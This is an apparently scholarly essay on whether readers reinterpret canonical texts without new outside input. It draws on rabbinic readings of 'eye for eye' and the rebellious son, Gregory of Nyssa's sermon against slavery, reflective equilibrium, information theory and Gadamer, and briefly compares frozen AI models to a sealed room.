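# Whether reinterpretation of canonical texts ever happens without new outside input

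## What would count as reinterpretation without new outside input?

Many religious and legal communities live under a text that they may not rewrite. Jews do not edit the Torah, Muslims do not edit the Quran, and American judges have to work with the Constitution as it stands. Yet these communities have changed a great deal in what they demand, allow and admire, often because people came to read the same words differently. Some scholars think this happens through reasoning inside the tradition, as readers work out what the text had implied all along, while others think that society changes what readers believe, and readers then find their new beliefs in the text. It is hard to say whether reasoning is ever enough by itself without first defining "by itself", and an old case from Jewish law can help with that.

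### An eye for an eye

Exodus 21:24 prescribes "eye for eye, tooth for tooth", and Leviticus 24:19–20 says that whoever maims a neighbour is to suffer the same injury. Legal historians call this kind of rule talion. But the rabbis who compiled the Mishnah, the earliest large collection of rabbinic law, in Roman Palestine around 200 CE required the assailant to pay money instead. As the historian Yoni Pomeranz explains in *Rabbinic Battery Law in Light of Roman Rule*, the payment covered the injury, pain, medical costs, time lost in recovery, and shame. A court valued the injury itself by estimating how much less the victim would now sell for as a slave.

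Later rabbis collected arguments for reading "eye for eye" as monetary compensation in the *Babylonian Talmud*, a record of rabbinic debate (Bava Kamma 83b–84a). Rabbi Dostai ben Judah, in the translation printed in Posen Library's *Bavli Bava Kamma*, asked what a court should do when one man's eye is big and the other's is little. Leviticus 24:22 demands "one manner of law" for all, and a small eye does not equal a large one, so he concluded that the penalty has to be money. Rabbi Simeon bar Yohai raised the case of a blind man who blinds somebody else. The blind man has no sight left to lose, so literal retaliation cannot be a single law for everyone. The school of Rabbi Ishmael based its argument on the verb in Leviticus 24:20, which ends "so shall it be given to him". They held that giving applies only to money.

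An anonymous editor answers each of them. If unequal size ruled out retaliation, no court could execute a small man for killing a large one. The law takes sight for sight, regardless of size. As for the blind offender, perhaps the court blinds where it can and releases the man where it can't, just as it already had to release a killer who was dying of a fatal disease. The argument from the verb also meets an objection, since the same verse has the assailant "giving" a wound, where the verb can't mean paying money. Its defenders replied that verse 19 had already laid down the rule, so the repetition in verse 20 must teach something further, and the editor leaves that reply unanswered. On folio 84a the editor rebuts one argument after another that rests on practical difficulties, but lets the ones that rest on wording stand.

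One early rabbi, Eliezer, said that "an eye for an eye" literally meant the offender's eye. The later rabbis could not believe that he disagreed with all his colleagues, and Rav Ashi decided that Eliezer had only meant that the court should base compensation on the value of the offender's eye instead of the victim's. People who treat a plain dissent this way have settled on their answer before the argument begins. They may have been defending a practice they had inherited or a conviction they had acquired, and we can't tell which from the text.

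In *The Rabbinic and Roman Laws of Personal Injury* (2015), Pomeranz attributes the rabbis' shift away from talion (an eye for an eye) directly to Roman influence, while adding that they reshaped what they took. The Twelve Tables, the Roman law code of about 450 BCE, also allowed talion unless the parties settled, but the Romans had replaced it with money damages long before the Mishnah. The Lex Aquilia measured harm to a slave by the loss in market price. A separate action for insult let a free Roman sue over damaged honour, and rank affected how grave the insult was. The Mishnah's rules on injury and shame look a good deal like these. Rabbinic courts also had to compete with Roman ones for litigants, and blinding people may have begun to seem primitive next to what a Roman court offered.

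The slave price is the best evidence for this, because nothing in "eye for eye" would lead a reader to price a free man as a slave. Payment alone is much weaker evidence, since people have come up with it repeatedly. Schmid points out in *The monetization and demonetization of the human body* that payment comes before talion in the surviving law books of Mesopotamia. The laws of Ur-Nammu (about 2100 BCE) set payments of 40 shekels of silver for a nose and 2 for a tooth, and those of Eshnunna (about 1770 BCE) set 60 for an eye. Hammurabi's laws (about 1750 BCE) prescribed an eye for an eye between free men and kept payment for injuries to their inferiors.

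Even the rabbis' arguments have close Roman parallels. Gellius, in *Noctes Atticae* (translated 1927), stages a second-century conversation in which the philosopher Favorinus objects that nobody can break a limb in exactly the way another limb was broken. The jurist Sextus Caecilius replies that the old lawgivers never meant the two injuries to balance on a scale. This is roughly Dostai's objection and the editor's answer to it. Either the argument spread between the two traditions, or it is obvious enough that people thinking about talion reach it independently.

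Knowing about fines was not enough by itself. In *De Specialibus Legibus*, written in Alexandria in the early first century, Philo showed that he knew of lawgivers who imposed money penalties for assault, but he condemned them because he thought a punishment should resemble the offence. He held that a man who strikes out a free man's eye should lose his own. Late in the same century, in *The Antiquities of the Jews*, Josephus described a halfway position in which the offender loses the same body part as the victim unless the victim chooses to accept money.

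### What the words have to mean

A canonical text here is one that a community treats as binding and closed to rewriting, such as a scripture or a constitution. For example, the rabbis could add rulings about Exodus, but they could not change "eye" to "the price of an eye" in the text itself. A reinterpretation is a new reading of an unchanged text that changes what the community considers required, permitted or valuable.

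Although it is not obvious, the rabbis' reading of "eye for eye" as payment departed enough from earlier readings to meet the definition, whatever Exodus originally meant. Maimonides, the twelfth-century codifier, denied that anything had changed. In *The Laws of Injury and Damages* he wrote that payment was the law Moses received at Sinai and that every Jewish court since Joshua's had applied it. Philo and Josephus make this hard to accept as history, because they show that educated Jews of the first century still read the law as one of bodily punishment, while the rabbis of the Mishnah did not. Schmid thinks Exodus 21 already meant payment, because the Hebrew verb in "you shall give life for life, eye for eye" means paying a sum everywhere else in the surrounding law collection. The school of Ishmael had relied on the same verb in Leviticus. The editors at Posen Library write that the phrase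 seems metaphorical in Exodus and entirely literal in Leviticus. If that is right, the rabbis recovered the original meaning in Exodus but overrode it in Leviticus.

The definition also needs a starting date, and whatever interpreters already knew or believed on that date does not count as new input. *How Exodus Revises the Laws of Hammurabi* argues that the assault laws in Exodus draw directly on Hammurabi's, while *An Eye for an Eye or for Shekels* (2024) uses fragments of cuneiform law from Hazor, in Canaan, to suggest local roots. On either account, foreign law entered the text before the text closed, so later readers inherited it. Roman law is harder to classify. Roman rules on damages are new input if the starting date is 200 BCE, before Roman rule in Judea, but not if it is 150 CE, because the rabbis had grown up with them. Under the later date, a rabbi who first connected those rules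 to the Exodus laws in 160 CE would have produced a new reading without new input, even though the decisive idea had come from abroad.

Outside input is anything that reaches interpreters after the starting date from beyond the text and its existing commentary. Internal change is reinterpretation that the same interpreters could have reached from the text and commentary they already had, along with whatever else they knew on the starting date.

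Changing a value is also different from applying an old value to something new. Hillel's reform of debt law, from around the turn of the era, is a clear case of applying an old value. The Torah cancels debts every seventh year. As that year approached, lenders stopped lending to the poor, and the rule began to hurt the people it was meant to protect. Hillel therefore introduced a legal device, the prozbul, that kept the loans collectable. *The Motivation for Instituting Changes in Halakha 2*, a lecture from an Israeli religious academy, treats this as loyalty to the law's purpose under changed conditions. It conjectures that the same was true of the later device that let Jews lend at interest, because in an economy of traders a loan was no longer a way of exploiting the desperate.

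A rough way to tell the two apart is to imagine explaining the new conditions to the earlier readers and asking whether they would then accept the new ruling by their own standards. Someone who cared about the poor and learned that people had stopped lending could well have agreed with Hillel. Philo, by contrast, already knew about fines for assault and thought them wrong. As far as one can tell, the rabbis had no relevant information that he lacked, so they seem to have disagreed with him about value, specifically whether justice for a lost eye requires the offender to suffer the same injury.

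The new value is harder to identify than people tend to assume. The lecture quotes Rabbi Baruch Epstein, a modern commentator who found it inconceivable that God would command anything as cruel and pointless as gouging out an eye. Milgrom (1996), in *Lex Talionis and the Rabbis*, sees a "troubled rabbinic conscience" in the debate. That may well be true, but the rabbis quoted above argue about equality and verbs, and it is the pagan Favorinus who mentions cruelty.

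### What can come in, and what is already there

Outside input comes in several kinds, and they need not arrive separately.

- Facts. Suppose physicians had told the rabbis how often a blinded man dies of it; that would have borne on another argument in the Talmud, that the law takes an eye and never an eye and a life.
- Unprecedented cases. A donkey bites off a child's hand, and Rav Papa bar Samuel has to work out which of the payments for assault apply when the assailant is an animal.
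- Testimony and moral experience. The child's father tells the court that pricing his son as a slave is degrading.
- Borrowed ideas. The slave price itself, if Pomeranz is right about the Lex Aquilia.
- Political or economic pressure. Lenders close their purses before the seventh year.
- New readers. John Calvin, a sixteenth-century Christian with no stake in rabbinic practice, took the law literally, and in the commentary hosted by CCEL, an online library of Christian texts, called it vain to object that injuries never match exactly.

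Moral experience is the kind of outside input most easily missed, because it may tell readers nothing they couldn't have written down beforehand. Rabbi Hayyim of Volozhin, whom the lecture also quotes, had to rule on women whose husbands had vanished and who could not remarry without proof of death. He admitted to a stricter colleague that he too had passed over the lenient options he found while studying, until he became responsible for the whole region, though he had the same books before and after.

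Readers can also reach new interpretations from the texts they already have, most plainly by inference. Numbers 35:31 forbids taking a ransom for the life of a murderer, from which the rabbis concluded that one may take a ransom for a limb. Readers can also notice a contradiction late. Schmid observes that "life for life", taken literally in a passage about accidental harm, conflicts with the refuge that Exodus 21:13 offers to those who kill without intent. Finally, readers can connect passages that nobody had connected before. Rav Ashi tied the word "for" in "eye for eye" to the "for" in "ox for ox", where it means compensation, and when that link looked weak he moved to a third verse, about the fine for rape.

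Minority readings are another source of reinterpretation within a tradition. The Talmud preserves Eliezer's literal view even while the rabbis explain it away, and a later reader could revive it. *Before Sinai* reports Rabbi Aharon Lichtenstein's observation that Jewish law may allow reliance on a rejected minority opinion in extenuating circumstances. Those circumstances usually come from outside the tradition, even though the opinion is already part of it.

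The last possible sources of change are copying error and chance. In the donkey case, as Pomeranz notes in the 2015 article, manuscripts differ on who corrected Rav Papa and whether he was told "ass" or "ox". The difference matters little there. Elsewhere, a copying error could change a law while everyone involved believed the text had stayed the same, and neither reasoning nor outside input would have caused the change.

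### The sealed room

These pieces let us test a reading by asking whether the interpreters would have reached it if they had been cut off from the world on the starting date, with only their books and unlimited time.

If the starting date is 200 BCE and input is defined narrowly as facts and testimony, the rabbis' reading of "eye for an eye" seems to count as reinterpretation without new outside input. None of the arguments above depends on anything discovered later. Everyone in 200 BCE knew that eyes differ in size and that some people are blind, and the verse in Numbers, the verb in Leviticus and the ox in Exodus were already in the text.

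On a wide definition, any change in the reader counts as input, so the Mishnah's reading of "an eye for an eye" as monetary compensation no longer qualifies as reinterpretation without outside input. The rabbis of the Mishnah had lived all their lives under Roman rule. They saw Roman courts award damages and had absorbed, or were resisting, Roman ideas of honour. This experience may have made it seem natural to put a price on an eye, even though they had learned no new fact about eyes. We can't know whether they would have reached the same reading outside the empire. Some scholars go further and hold that all reading is shaped by the reader's own time.

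The narrow definition would not count even two centuries of foreign rule as outside input if it brought readers no new facts. The wide definition, taken strictly, makes the question pointless because coming to a new reading is itself a change in the reader, so every reinterpretation would involve new input by definition. It is usable only if it excludes changes produced by study itself and counts those that come from anything else.

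Readers who could derive a reading without outside input would not necessarily adopt it. With methods as flexible as Rav Ashi's and unlimited time, readers in a sealed room could probably justify payment. They could probably justify blinding too, since the editor of the Talmud defends it well in passing. Showing that a reading is derivable from the books is therefore fairly easy. The real test is to explain why readers would settle on one derivable reading and drop the other, and Roman courts, or a settled view of what God could possibly want, might have made the difference.

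People now ask the same question about AI models, because a model's situation resembles the sealed room more closely than any scholar's ever has. Developers train a language model on text, which sets its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. After training, they commonly release it as a frozen model, one whose weights no longer change, and people keep consulting it about law, scripture and ethics. Many developers also write principles for their models to follow, which raises the question of whether a model could come to interpret those principles differently from how its developers taught it to. But a frozen model can still receive new input through its context, which is all the text available to it when it answers, including instructions, conversation, documents and stored notes. If the starting date is the day training ended, then everything in the weights is old, however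 foreign its origin, and a court ruling that a user pastes into the conversation the next morning is outside input.

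## Can reasoning over an unchanged text produce a new value?

The case for internal change starts with the fact that nobody who lives under a large canonical text has ever worked out everything that follows from it. If a community's books contain premises that no one has yet combined, a reader could combine them and derive a duty that earlier readers had missed, without drawing on foreign law or new experience.

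### New readings from old words

The most obvious way to get a new value from an unchanged text is to draw a consequence that nobody had noticed. John Henry Newman, a Victorian theologian and Catholic convert, gave an example in *An Essay on the Development of Christian Doctrine* (1845). Early Christians believed that baptism washes away sin and that nobody can receive it twice, so they had to decide what became of people who sinned gravely afterwards. The church worked out a system of penance. Since many people die before finishing their penance, it came to teach, on Newman's account, that they finish it after death, in purgatory. This required no new revelation, but the question became urgent only as the baptised went on sinning in large numbers, above all when the emperor Decius ordered sacrifices to the Roman gods in about 250 and many Christians complied.

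Readers can also find that two passages conflict. *Contradictions Between Midrash Halakha and the Plain Sense of Scripture* (Bazak, 2022) traces some rabbinic departures from the plain sense to contradictions within Scripture. Posen Library's *Bavli Sanhedrin*, a translation from the Talmud's volume on courts, contains an example. Deuteronomy 13 commands the Israelites to burn a city that has turned to idols, along with all its goods. Deuteronomy 12 tells them to destroy the altars and images of other gods but never to treat the Lord that way. Rabbi Eliezer reasoned that Deuteronomy 12 forbids burning a mezuzah, the small sacred scroll on a Jewish doorpost. If a city has even one, nobody can burn everything in it, so the law can't apply. Hardly any Jewish town would have lacked a mezuzah, so his reading in effect abolished the penalty.

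A reader may also decide that a general principle outranks a specific rule. The Torah forbids work on the Sabbath on pain of death, but in Leviticus 18:5 God also gives his laws so that people may live by them. In the Babylonian Talmud (Yoma 85b), the sage Samuel takes this to mean that they should not die by them, and so saving a life overrides the Sabbath. The verse had been available for centuries. According to 1 Maccabees, about a thousand Jews let the Seleucid king's soldiers kill them in the 160s BCE because they would not defend themselves on the Sabbath. The news of their deaths persuaded Mattathias and his followers to fight on it. They cited no verse, but reasoned that otherwise nobody would be left.

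### The son nobody stoned

The most extreme method is to narrow a rule until it never applies. Under Deuteronomy 21:18–21, the parents of a defiant son who is a glutton and a drunkard bring him to the elders, and the men of the town stone him to death.

The rabbis kept this law but applied it only to sons, and only between the first signs of puberty and full physical maturity, as Sefaria's *Rabbis Against Children Getting Stoned* sets out from the Mishnah. The boy had to eat a fixed measure of meat and drink a half-log of Italian wine, roughly a glassful. *Sanhedrin 71*, an older translation of the same page of Talmud, adds more conditions. He must steal from his father and eat the proceeds on somebody else's property, and both parents must want him punished. They must "lay hold on him", so neither may be missing a hand; bring him out, so neither may be lame; and speak to the elders, so neither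 may be mute. The rabbis ruled out blind and deaf parents in the same way. A court of three has the boy flogged for a first offence. If he offends again, a court of twenty-three tries him, with the first three judges present.

Rabbi Judah went further. In the verse, the parents complain that the boy won't obey their voice, which Judah took to mean that they must have the same voice, and therefore also the same appearance and height. An anonymous teaching on the same page says that there never was a stubborn and rebellious son and never will be, and that the law exists so that people can be rewarded for studying it. The Talmud credits this teaching either to Judah or to Rabbi Simeon, who had asked whether a father and mother would really have their son stoned for eating some meat and drinking some wine. Rabbi Jonathan replied that he had seen such a son and sat on his grave.

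It is hard to say how much of this came out of the text. Judah's argument starts from a word in the verse, but a requirement about voice doesn't imply one about height. The majority overruled him and, as My Jewish Learning's *Sanhedrin 71* explains, required only that the parents be of one mind. Simeon cites no verse. Sacks, in *stubborn and rebellious sons*, thinks the apparent harshness of the law led Simeon to his view, which seems right. But Deuteronomy doesn't specify amounts of meat and wine. The rabbis added them, which made the offence look much pettier than a long record of defiance, so Simeon was partly recoiling from details his own colleagues had supplied.

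The editor of the Talmud seems to have noticed how strict the method was. After the rule about disabled parents, he asks whether it proves that one must always read Scripture exactly as written. He answers that it doesn't, because this verse is superfluous and can therefore be read as teaching something extra. The rabbis, who took "eye for eye" to mean money, did not always read literally, so something other than the words must have determined how strictly they read a verse.

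Distaste for the penalty is the most obvious explanation for the narrowing, but it can't explain all of it. Some rabbis defended the law. In the Mishnah, the court tries the boy for what he will become, since it is better for him to die innocent than guilty. *The Trouble with the Rebellious Child*, an essay from the Jewish Theological Seminary, describes this as one of two rabbinic responses, alongside the claim that the case never arises. The rabbis also narrowed a law that threatened nobody's life. In Leviticus 14, the priest condemns a house with a kind of leprosy in its walls. Rabbi Eleazar, Simeon's son, noticed that the verse has both "walls" and "wall", concluded that the mark must lie across a corner, and required it to be two beans long and one bean wide. The Talmud says that no such house ever existed, the same formula it uses for the rebellious child. Perhaps some of the narrowing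 came simply from clever people studying a text all day.

The rabbis also gave up little by narrowing the law. By the Talmud's own account (Sanhedrin 41a), Jewish courts had stopped trying capital cases forty years before the Temple fell in 70 CE, so a rabbi who ruled out stoning in 150 CE had no power to impose it anyway.

### Three beliefs that cannot all be true

A numerical example helps show what reasoning contributes. Suppose a believer holds that every person bears God's image (A) and that one person may own another (B). A has a weight of 9 and B a weight of 5, according to how firmly the believer holds each. The believer sees no conflict between them for years, then realizes that nobody may own what bears God's image (C), and holds this with a weight of 6. Any two of these beliefs are compatible, but all three are not, so the believer must give one up. If the believer keeps the pair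 with the highest total weight, the result depends on how firmly B is held. At 5, B is given up, but at 7, the believer would keep B and reject C.

| Pair kept | Belief dropped | Total if B weighs 5 | Total if B weighs 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | B, that one person may own another | 15 | 15 |
| A and B | C, that nobody may own God's image | 14 | 16 |
| B and C | A, that everyone bears God's image | 11 | 13 |

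The believer gives up slavery if B has a weight of 5, but keeps it and decides that C must have been a mistake if B has a weight of 7. In both cases the believer finds the conflict by reasoning, but how they resolve it depends on the weights.

Keeping the heaviest pair means dropping the lightest belief. As long as that isn't A, its exact weight makes no difference, and the choice is between B and C. Two people can revere God's image equally and still disagree about slavery because one of them finds C slightly less obvious than B. A slaveholder's livelihood depends on B, which presumably adds to its weight. A reader may also have brought C to the text, since Genesis has God making people in his image but contains no rule about what that implies for buying and selling them.

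Real convictions don't come with numbers, and people can resolve conflicts between them in other ways, such as redefining a term, as the Roman philosopher Seneca did when he held that a master owns only the slave's body, not the mind. But the example resembles what philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Nelson Goodman described the idea for logic in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). We justify rules of inference by checking them against inferences we accept, and justify particular inferences by checking them against the rules. When the two conflict, we give up whichever we are less willing to keep. John Rawls named the method and applied it to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Someone starts with considered judgments, such as that religious intolerance is unjust, drafts principles that would explain them, and revises principles and judgments in turn until they fit.

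Rawls later distinguished a narrow equilibrium, in which people make their existing beliefs consistent, from a wide one, which they reach after weighing rival moral theories and the arguments for them. Readers with no new outside input can reach the first. They can reach the second only to the extent that their books preserve rival views, as the Talmud preserves opinions it rejects. Rawls also allows people to drop any belief, whereas readers of a canonical text have to keep every sentence and can change only its meaning, its scope or what takes precedence over it.

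Richard Brandt objected in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that making convictions coherent does not improve them if they began as prejudices. The table partly supports him, because the procedure runs equally smoothly in both columns. But Brandt was asking whether the method leads to justified moral beliefs. Internal change requires only new beliefs, and the method can produce those whether or not they are justified.

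### Does inference add anything?

There is a formal argument that a reader who works from the text alone can't add anything to it. Let M be the source that shaped a text, for instance what a lawgiver had in mind. Let T be the text and R a reading of it. The mutual information I(M;T) measures, in bits, how much knowing the text reduces uncertainty about the source. If a reader makes R from T alone, then

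I(M;R) ≤ I(M;T).

This is the data processing inequality, and its proof is short. One can split the information that T and R together carry about M in two ways:

I(M;T) + I(M;R|T) = I(M;R) + I(M;T|R).

I(M;R|T) is the information the reading gives about the source to someone who already has the text. It is zero because the reader used only the text. The last term, I(M;T|R), can't be negative, so I(M;R) can't exceed I(M;T).

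Suppose a lawgiver was equally likely to have meant any of four things, and the law's wording rules out two of them. The wording removes one of the two bits of uncertainty about what the lawgiver meant. A scholar then studies the law for forty years and declares one of the two remaining meanings correct. This conclusion is more definite than the text, but it still carries at most one bit about what the lawgiver meant, because the scholar made the final choice.

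Actual readers also bring a background, such as knowledge of the language and of ancient customs. If B now stands for that background, the bound becomes

I(M;R) ≤ I(M;T,B) = I(M;T) + I(M;B|T).

The extra term is what the reader knows about the source that the text doesn't provide. If the scholar can tell from background knowledge which of the two remaining meanings the lawgiver intended, the limit rises to two bits.

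The inequality is correct, but it limits only what readers can recover about the source. That is a problem for people like Maimonides, who claimed that the rabbis' reading was the original meaning, because study can't add evidence for this beyond what the text and the reader's background already contain. The inequality does not rule out new values. A reader who concludes that people made in God's image must not be sold may be right or wrong about slavery without having learned anything more about whoever wrote Genesis.

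Deduction raises a related puzzle. *The enduring scandal of deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2008) starts from the common idea that a statement is more informative the more possibilities it rules out. The information in a statement P is then −log Pr(P), so a statement with a one-in-two chance of being true carries one bit, while a logical truth has probability 1 and carries none. But whenever a conclusion follows from some premises, "if the premises, then the conclusion" is a logical truth. It seems to follow that no one ever learns anything new from a valid argument. Jaakko Hintikka called this the scandal of deduction in 1973. Michael Dummett thought the conclusion plainly absurd, because it would mean that anyone who accepted the axioms of a mathematical theory already knew all its theorems.

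One old reply, from Carl Hempel, is that deduction produces only psychological novelty, by making us realise what we had already committed ourselves to. Wittgenstein thought that in a good enough notation we could see what follows from what. But no mechanical procedure can settle every question in the logic of "all" and "some". Even in the logic of "and", "or" and "not", a full table of possibilities doubles with each added statement, so 30 independent statements need more than a billion rows. If no feasible procedure can derive the conclusion from the premises, it is odd to insist that the reader already had it.

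Hintikka's solution was to separate depth information, which deduction never increases, from surface information, which grows when an argument brings new individuals into consideration. On his account, however, arguments that use only "and", "or" and "not" remain trivial. D'Agostino and Floridi think some of these are informative too, because they require "virtual information", an assumption that the reasoner makes temporarily and that the premises don't contain. Suppose one rule forbids a certain food to priests and another forbids it to everyone who isn't a priest. To conclude that nobody may eat it, a reader has to suppose first that a man is a priest and then that he isn't, though neither rule settles which he is. The more deeply an argument nests such suppositions, the harder it is to find. *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* (D'Agostino 2013) describes deduction as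 informative but not empirical, and the case for internal change requires it to be both.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, reach a similar view from machine learning. They define epiplexity as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, and they argue that computation alone can increase it. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from the rules and by playing against itself, without studying human games. The rules are short, but the resulting networks are large and play better than any person. By the classical measures AlphaZero learned almost nothing, and Finzi and colleagues take this as a reason to find a better measure. Another example is Conway's Game of Life, in which a few rules for switching cells on and off produce shapes that travel and collide. An observer with limited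 computing power does better to learn how the shapes behave than to run the rules, as an unlimited observer could.

These replies refute the claim that deduction is empty, but they give less support to the claim that it can produce new values. AlphaZero's training produced strategies that nobody had programmed in, but it rewarded winning throughout. Where the premises already include values, deduction can yield a new requirement. Someone who accepts A and C but has never applied them to the servants at home will learn by doing so that owning those servants is wrong. But logic alone can't make that person give up B instead of C.

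### Traditions that grow from within

Newman thought that doctrine grows by more than deduction. He proposed seven tests for telling a genuine development from a corruption, and logical sequence was only one of them. Another was the power of assimilation, by which a living idea absorbs material from its surroundings and stays the same idea. He granted that incense, candles and holy water had pagan origins, but held that the church had made them its own. On his theory, doctrine takes in a good deal of outside material, but the direction of its growth comes from inside. He also thought that people in the middle of a development can't reliably judge whether it is genuine, and should therefore expect God to have provided an infallible authority to judge it. For Newman that authority is the church, so the church sets the weights in the table.

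Joseph B. Soloveitchik (1903–1993), the leading thinker of American Modern Orthodox Judaism, made a stronger claim for Jewish law. In a 1975 speech, he attacked colleagues who held that some rulings of the Talmudic sages depended on the social conditions of their day. One disputed presumption was that a woman would rather have almost any husband than live alone, which would make it harder to annul a bad marriage. According to the scholar Jeffrey Woolf's summary of the speech, quoted in Mosaic, the Torah has its own methods and values and needs no outside validation. Changes in society do affect Jewish law, but only through tools that the tradition provides.

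The sociologist Niklas Luhmann described legal systems as cognitively open and normatively closed, meaning that they take in facts from outside but not norms. Brafman uses this idea in *Systematicity and Normative Closure in Lithuanian Talmudism* to examine the school of Talmud study that Soloveitchik's grandfather Hayyim founded. The Talmud implies that nobody is flogged for keeping leavened bread over Passover, because the owner can repair the offence by removing the bread. Maimonides nevertheless prescribed flogging for anyone who buys leavened bread during the festival. Hayyim resolved the contradiction by distinguishing two views of the duty to remove the bread. He held that in the Talmud's passage the duty attaches to the bread, which someone must burn, while for Maimonides it attaches to the owner, who must get rid of the bread somehow. This solution is ingenious and entirely internal,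 but it changed nobody's values, and Hayyim offered no reason to prefer either view.

A closed system can still change in principle. The legal theorist Ernest Weinrib, whom Brafman discusses, holds that judges must recognise whatever existing laws entail and revise any that don't cohere with the rest. But people can also use closure to keep out criticism. The Talmud suggests that women don't read from the Torah in synagogue because of the honour of the congregation. When feminists object that this insults women, some traditionalists reply that "honour of the congregation" is a technical term that has nothing to do with honour.

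Brafman sees a solution in the work of Shimon Shkop (1860–1939), who had studied with Hayyim. Shkop looked for a single reason behind the Jewish law of damages and found it in ownership. He also observed that the Torah and the laws of other nations agree that whoever makes a thing owns it. Brafman hopes that carrying this reasoning further will lead Jewish law to principles it shares with law everywhere. That may be so, though Shkop was addressing the narrower question of who pays when somebody falls into a pit.

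The belief that Jewish law is self-contained may itself owe something to German philosophy. Brafman traces the ideal of a self-contained legal system to Leibniz. Soloveitchik, who compared the Talmudist to a mathematician in *Halakhic Man*, wrote his doctorate in Berlin on the neo-Kantian Hermann Cohen.

### Gregory of Nyssa on owning people

An early Christian sermon by Gregory, bishop of Nyssa in Cappadocia (now central Turkey), is a harder test of all this. It is the fourth in a series on Ecclesiastes that he preached in about 380, or perhaps a few years earlier, while he was in exile. In it he discusses Ecclesiastes 2:7, where the narrator lists slaves among his possessions, next to his cattle and sheep. Pearse (2019), in *A fuller extract from Gregory of Nyssa on the evils of slavery*, prints what Gregory said about the verse.

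Gregory first argues that all things are God's slaves (Psalm 119:91), so anyone who claims to own a person is taking God's property. The owner is also making laws in competition with God, because human nature is free and has free will. In Genesis 1:26 God gives people rule over fish, birds and animals, and Psalm 8 lists cattle, oxen and sheep, but neither list includes humans. Gregory then asks what price anyone could put on the likeness of God, and who could sell it. He answers that only God has that power, then corrects himself and says that not even God has it, because God's gifts are irrevocable (Romans 11:29) and God called people back to freedom after they had become slaves to sin.

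He then argues, almost comically, that since God made each person ruler of the earth and a slave's property is sold with the slave, whoever buys a slave ought to pay for the land, the islands and the sea. (Roman law, however, excluded a slave's property from the sale unless the contract included it.) He ends by saying that master and slave breathe the same air, have the same guts and turn into the same dust.

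In *Mirrors of Death, Images of God*, Breedlove and Fogleman (2024) find three main premises here: humans share one nature, that nature is free, and God made humans the owners of all creatures that lack reason. Gregory can plausibly get the first and third from Genesis. The second corresponds to C in the table, and its origin is less clear. It may come partly from Plato's line that virtue has no master, which Gregory often used. Scholars also dispute whether the theme of common humanity is Stoic or Christian. Gregory puts a general principle above the specific rule in Leviticus 25:44–46, which allows Israelites to buy slaves from the surrounding nations, without mentioning that rule.

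Augustine had the same books as Gregory, and in *The City of God* (book 19, chapter 15) he made the same observation about Genesis, that God gave people rule over beasts and not over one another. He nevertheless concluded that slavery is a just punishment for sin. He also didn't encourage Christian owners to free their slaves (Huffmaster 2019, *Slavery as a Foil*). Gregory thought God had already released people from slavery to sin, which would answer Augustine's argument, but Augustine believed in that release too. They seem to have disagreed mainly about how much it mattered.

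Gregory of Nyssa may have got his conviction from his family. In *The Life of St. Macrina*, he describes how his elder sister Macrina persuaded their mother to live on equal terms with her maids, eating the same food and sleeping in the same kind of bed. Ramelli (2019), in *Institutionalisation of religious individualisation*, believes that the family freed these slaves. Christensen, in *Sisters and Equals*, doubts it, because Gregory's account gives no sign that the women could leave. Everything we know about Macrina's household comes from Gregory, who had reasons to make her fit his theology, so his account is hard to use as independent evidence of what influenced him.

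Ramelli suggests other possible sources for Gregory's opposition to slavery. Eustathius of Sebaste, who taught Macrina, encouraged slaves to leave their masters without permission. Free people were falling into slavery through debt in Gregory's own day. Gregory also knew Philo's description of the Therapeutae, a Jewish ascetic group who refused to own slaves because they held that nature had made everyone free. Philo knew their view but still thought slaves indispensable, much as he had known about fines for assault and rejected them. In his writings on the Trinity, Gregory argued that nobody can divide the divine nature into master and slave, and then extended the point to human nature.

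These influences were not enough by themselves to turn someone against slavery, as Gregory's brother Basil shows. Basil had the same sister, the same Bible and the same teacher, Eustathius. Yet he owned slaves and thought slavery could benefit them. According to Christensen, he sent runaways who came to his monastery back to their masters unless the master was exceptionally cruel.

Whether this was internal change depends on the starting date. If it is the day Gregory began preparing the homily, then Plato, Philo, Eustathius and Macrina's dinner table all came earlier, and his argument depends on no later fact. Huffmaster adds that Gregory seems to have raised slavery only because the next verse mentioned it. On that starting date, the homily is about as clear an example as the ancient evidence offers of a new reading without new outside input. If the starting date is Gregory's birth in about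 335, nearly everything on Ramelli's list that affected him personally is outside input.

Gregory's new reading did not become a church rule. Huffmaster points out that the homily neither calls for abolition nor tells anyone to free slaves, and argues that Gregory was using slavery mainly to teach about God and pride. Ramelli replies with an Easter sermon of 379 in which, as she reads it, he urges all masters to free their slaves that day. In either case, church councils upheld masters' authority. In the 340s a council at Gangra condemned anyone who taught slaves to despise their masters in the name of piety, and in 451 the Council of Chalcedon forbade monasteries to take in slaves without their owners' consent. The historian Peter Garnsey, whom Huffmaster quotes, calls the homily unique in the surviving evidence. If a reinterpretation has to change what a community requires or permits, Gregory's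 reading did not qualify in his lifetime.

Some people near his circle did act. Melania the Elder, a Roman aristocrat turned ascetic, read nearly everything he wrote seven or eight times, by Ramelli's account. Her granddaughter, Melania the Younger, freed 8,000 slaves when she gave up her fortune. The rest reportedly preferred to stay slaves, and she sold them to her brother for three coins each.

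## Do interpreters always bring their own time to the text?

More than 1,400 years passed between Gregory of Nyssa's sermon against slavery and the British Parliament's 1807 vote to end the slave trade. Christians had the same Genesis throughout. If its words had been enough to turn readers against slavery, it is hard to see why most took so long. Many scholars conclude that whatever finally moved them came from outside the Bible.

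On this view, commentators bring outside material to a text while claiming only to draw out what it already contained, and they may sincerely believe that claim. People in every period know, fear and take for granted things that earlier readers did not, and they work these into their readings without labelling them. A thousand years of commentary would then mostly record what readers had picked up elsewhere.

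### Gadamer and Hirsch

The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer gave the most influential argument that interpreters always bring their own time to the text in *Truth and Method* (1960). He observed that nobody begins to read with an empty mind. Readers have to guess what kind of text they are reading to make sense of its first sentence, and they correct the guess as they go on. The guess rests on what Gadamer called prejudices, meaning judgments, true or false, that a person has already made. Readers can examine some of these, but only by relying on others, so they can't clear them all away before they start reading.

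Gadamer used the word "horizon" for what a person can see from a particular place in history. He argued that readers can't leave their own horizon for that of an ancient author, so understanding has to be a fusion of the two. He also held that applying a text is part of understanding it, not a later step. A judge who reads an old statute has to work out what it requires in the case at hand, and Gadamer thought all reading resembles this. He concluded that "we understand in a different way, if we understand at all."

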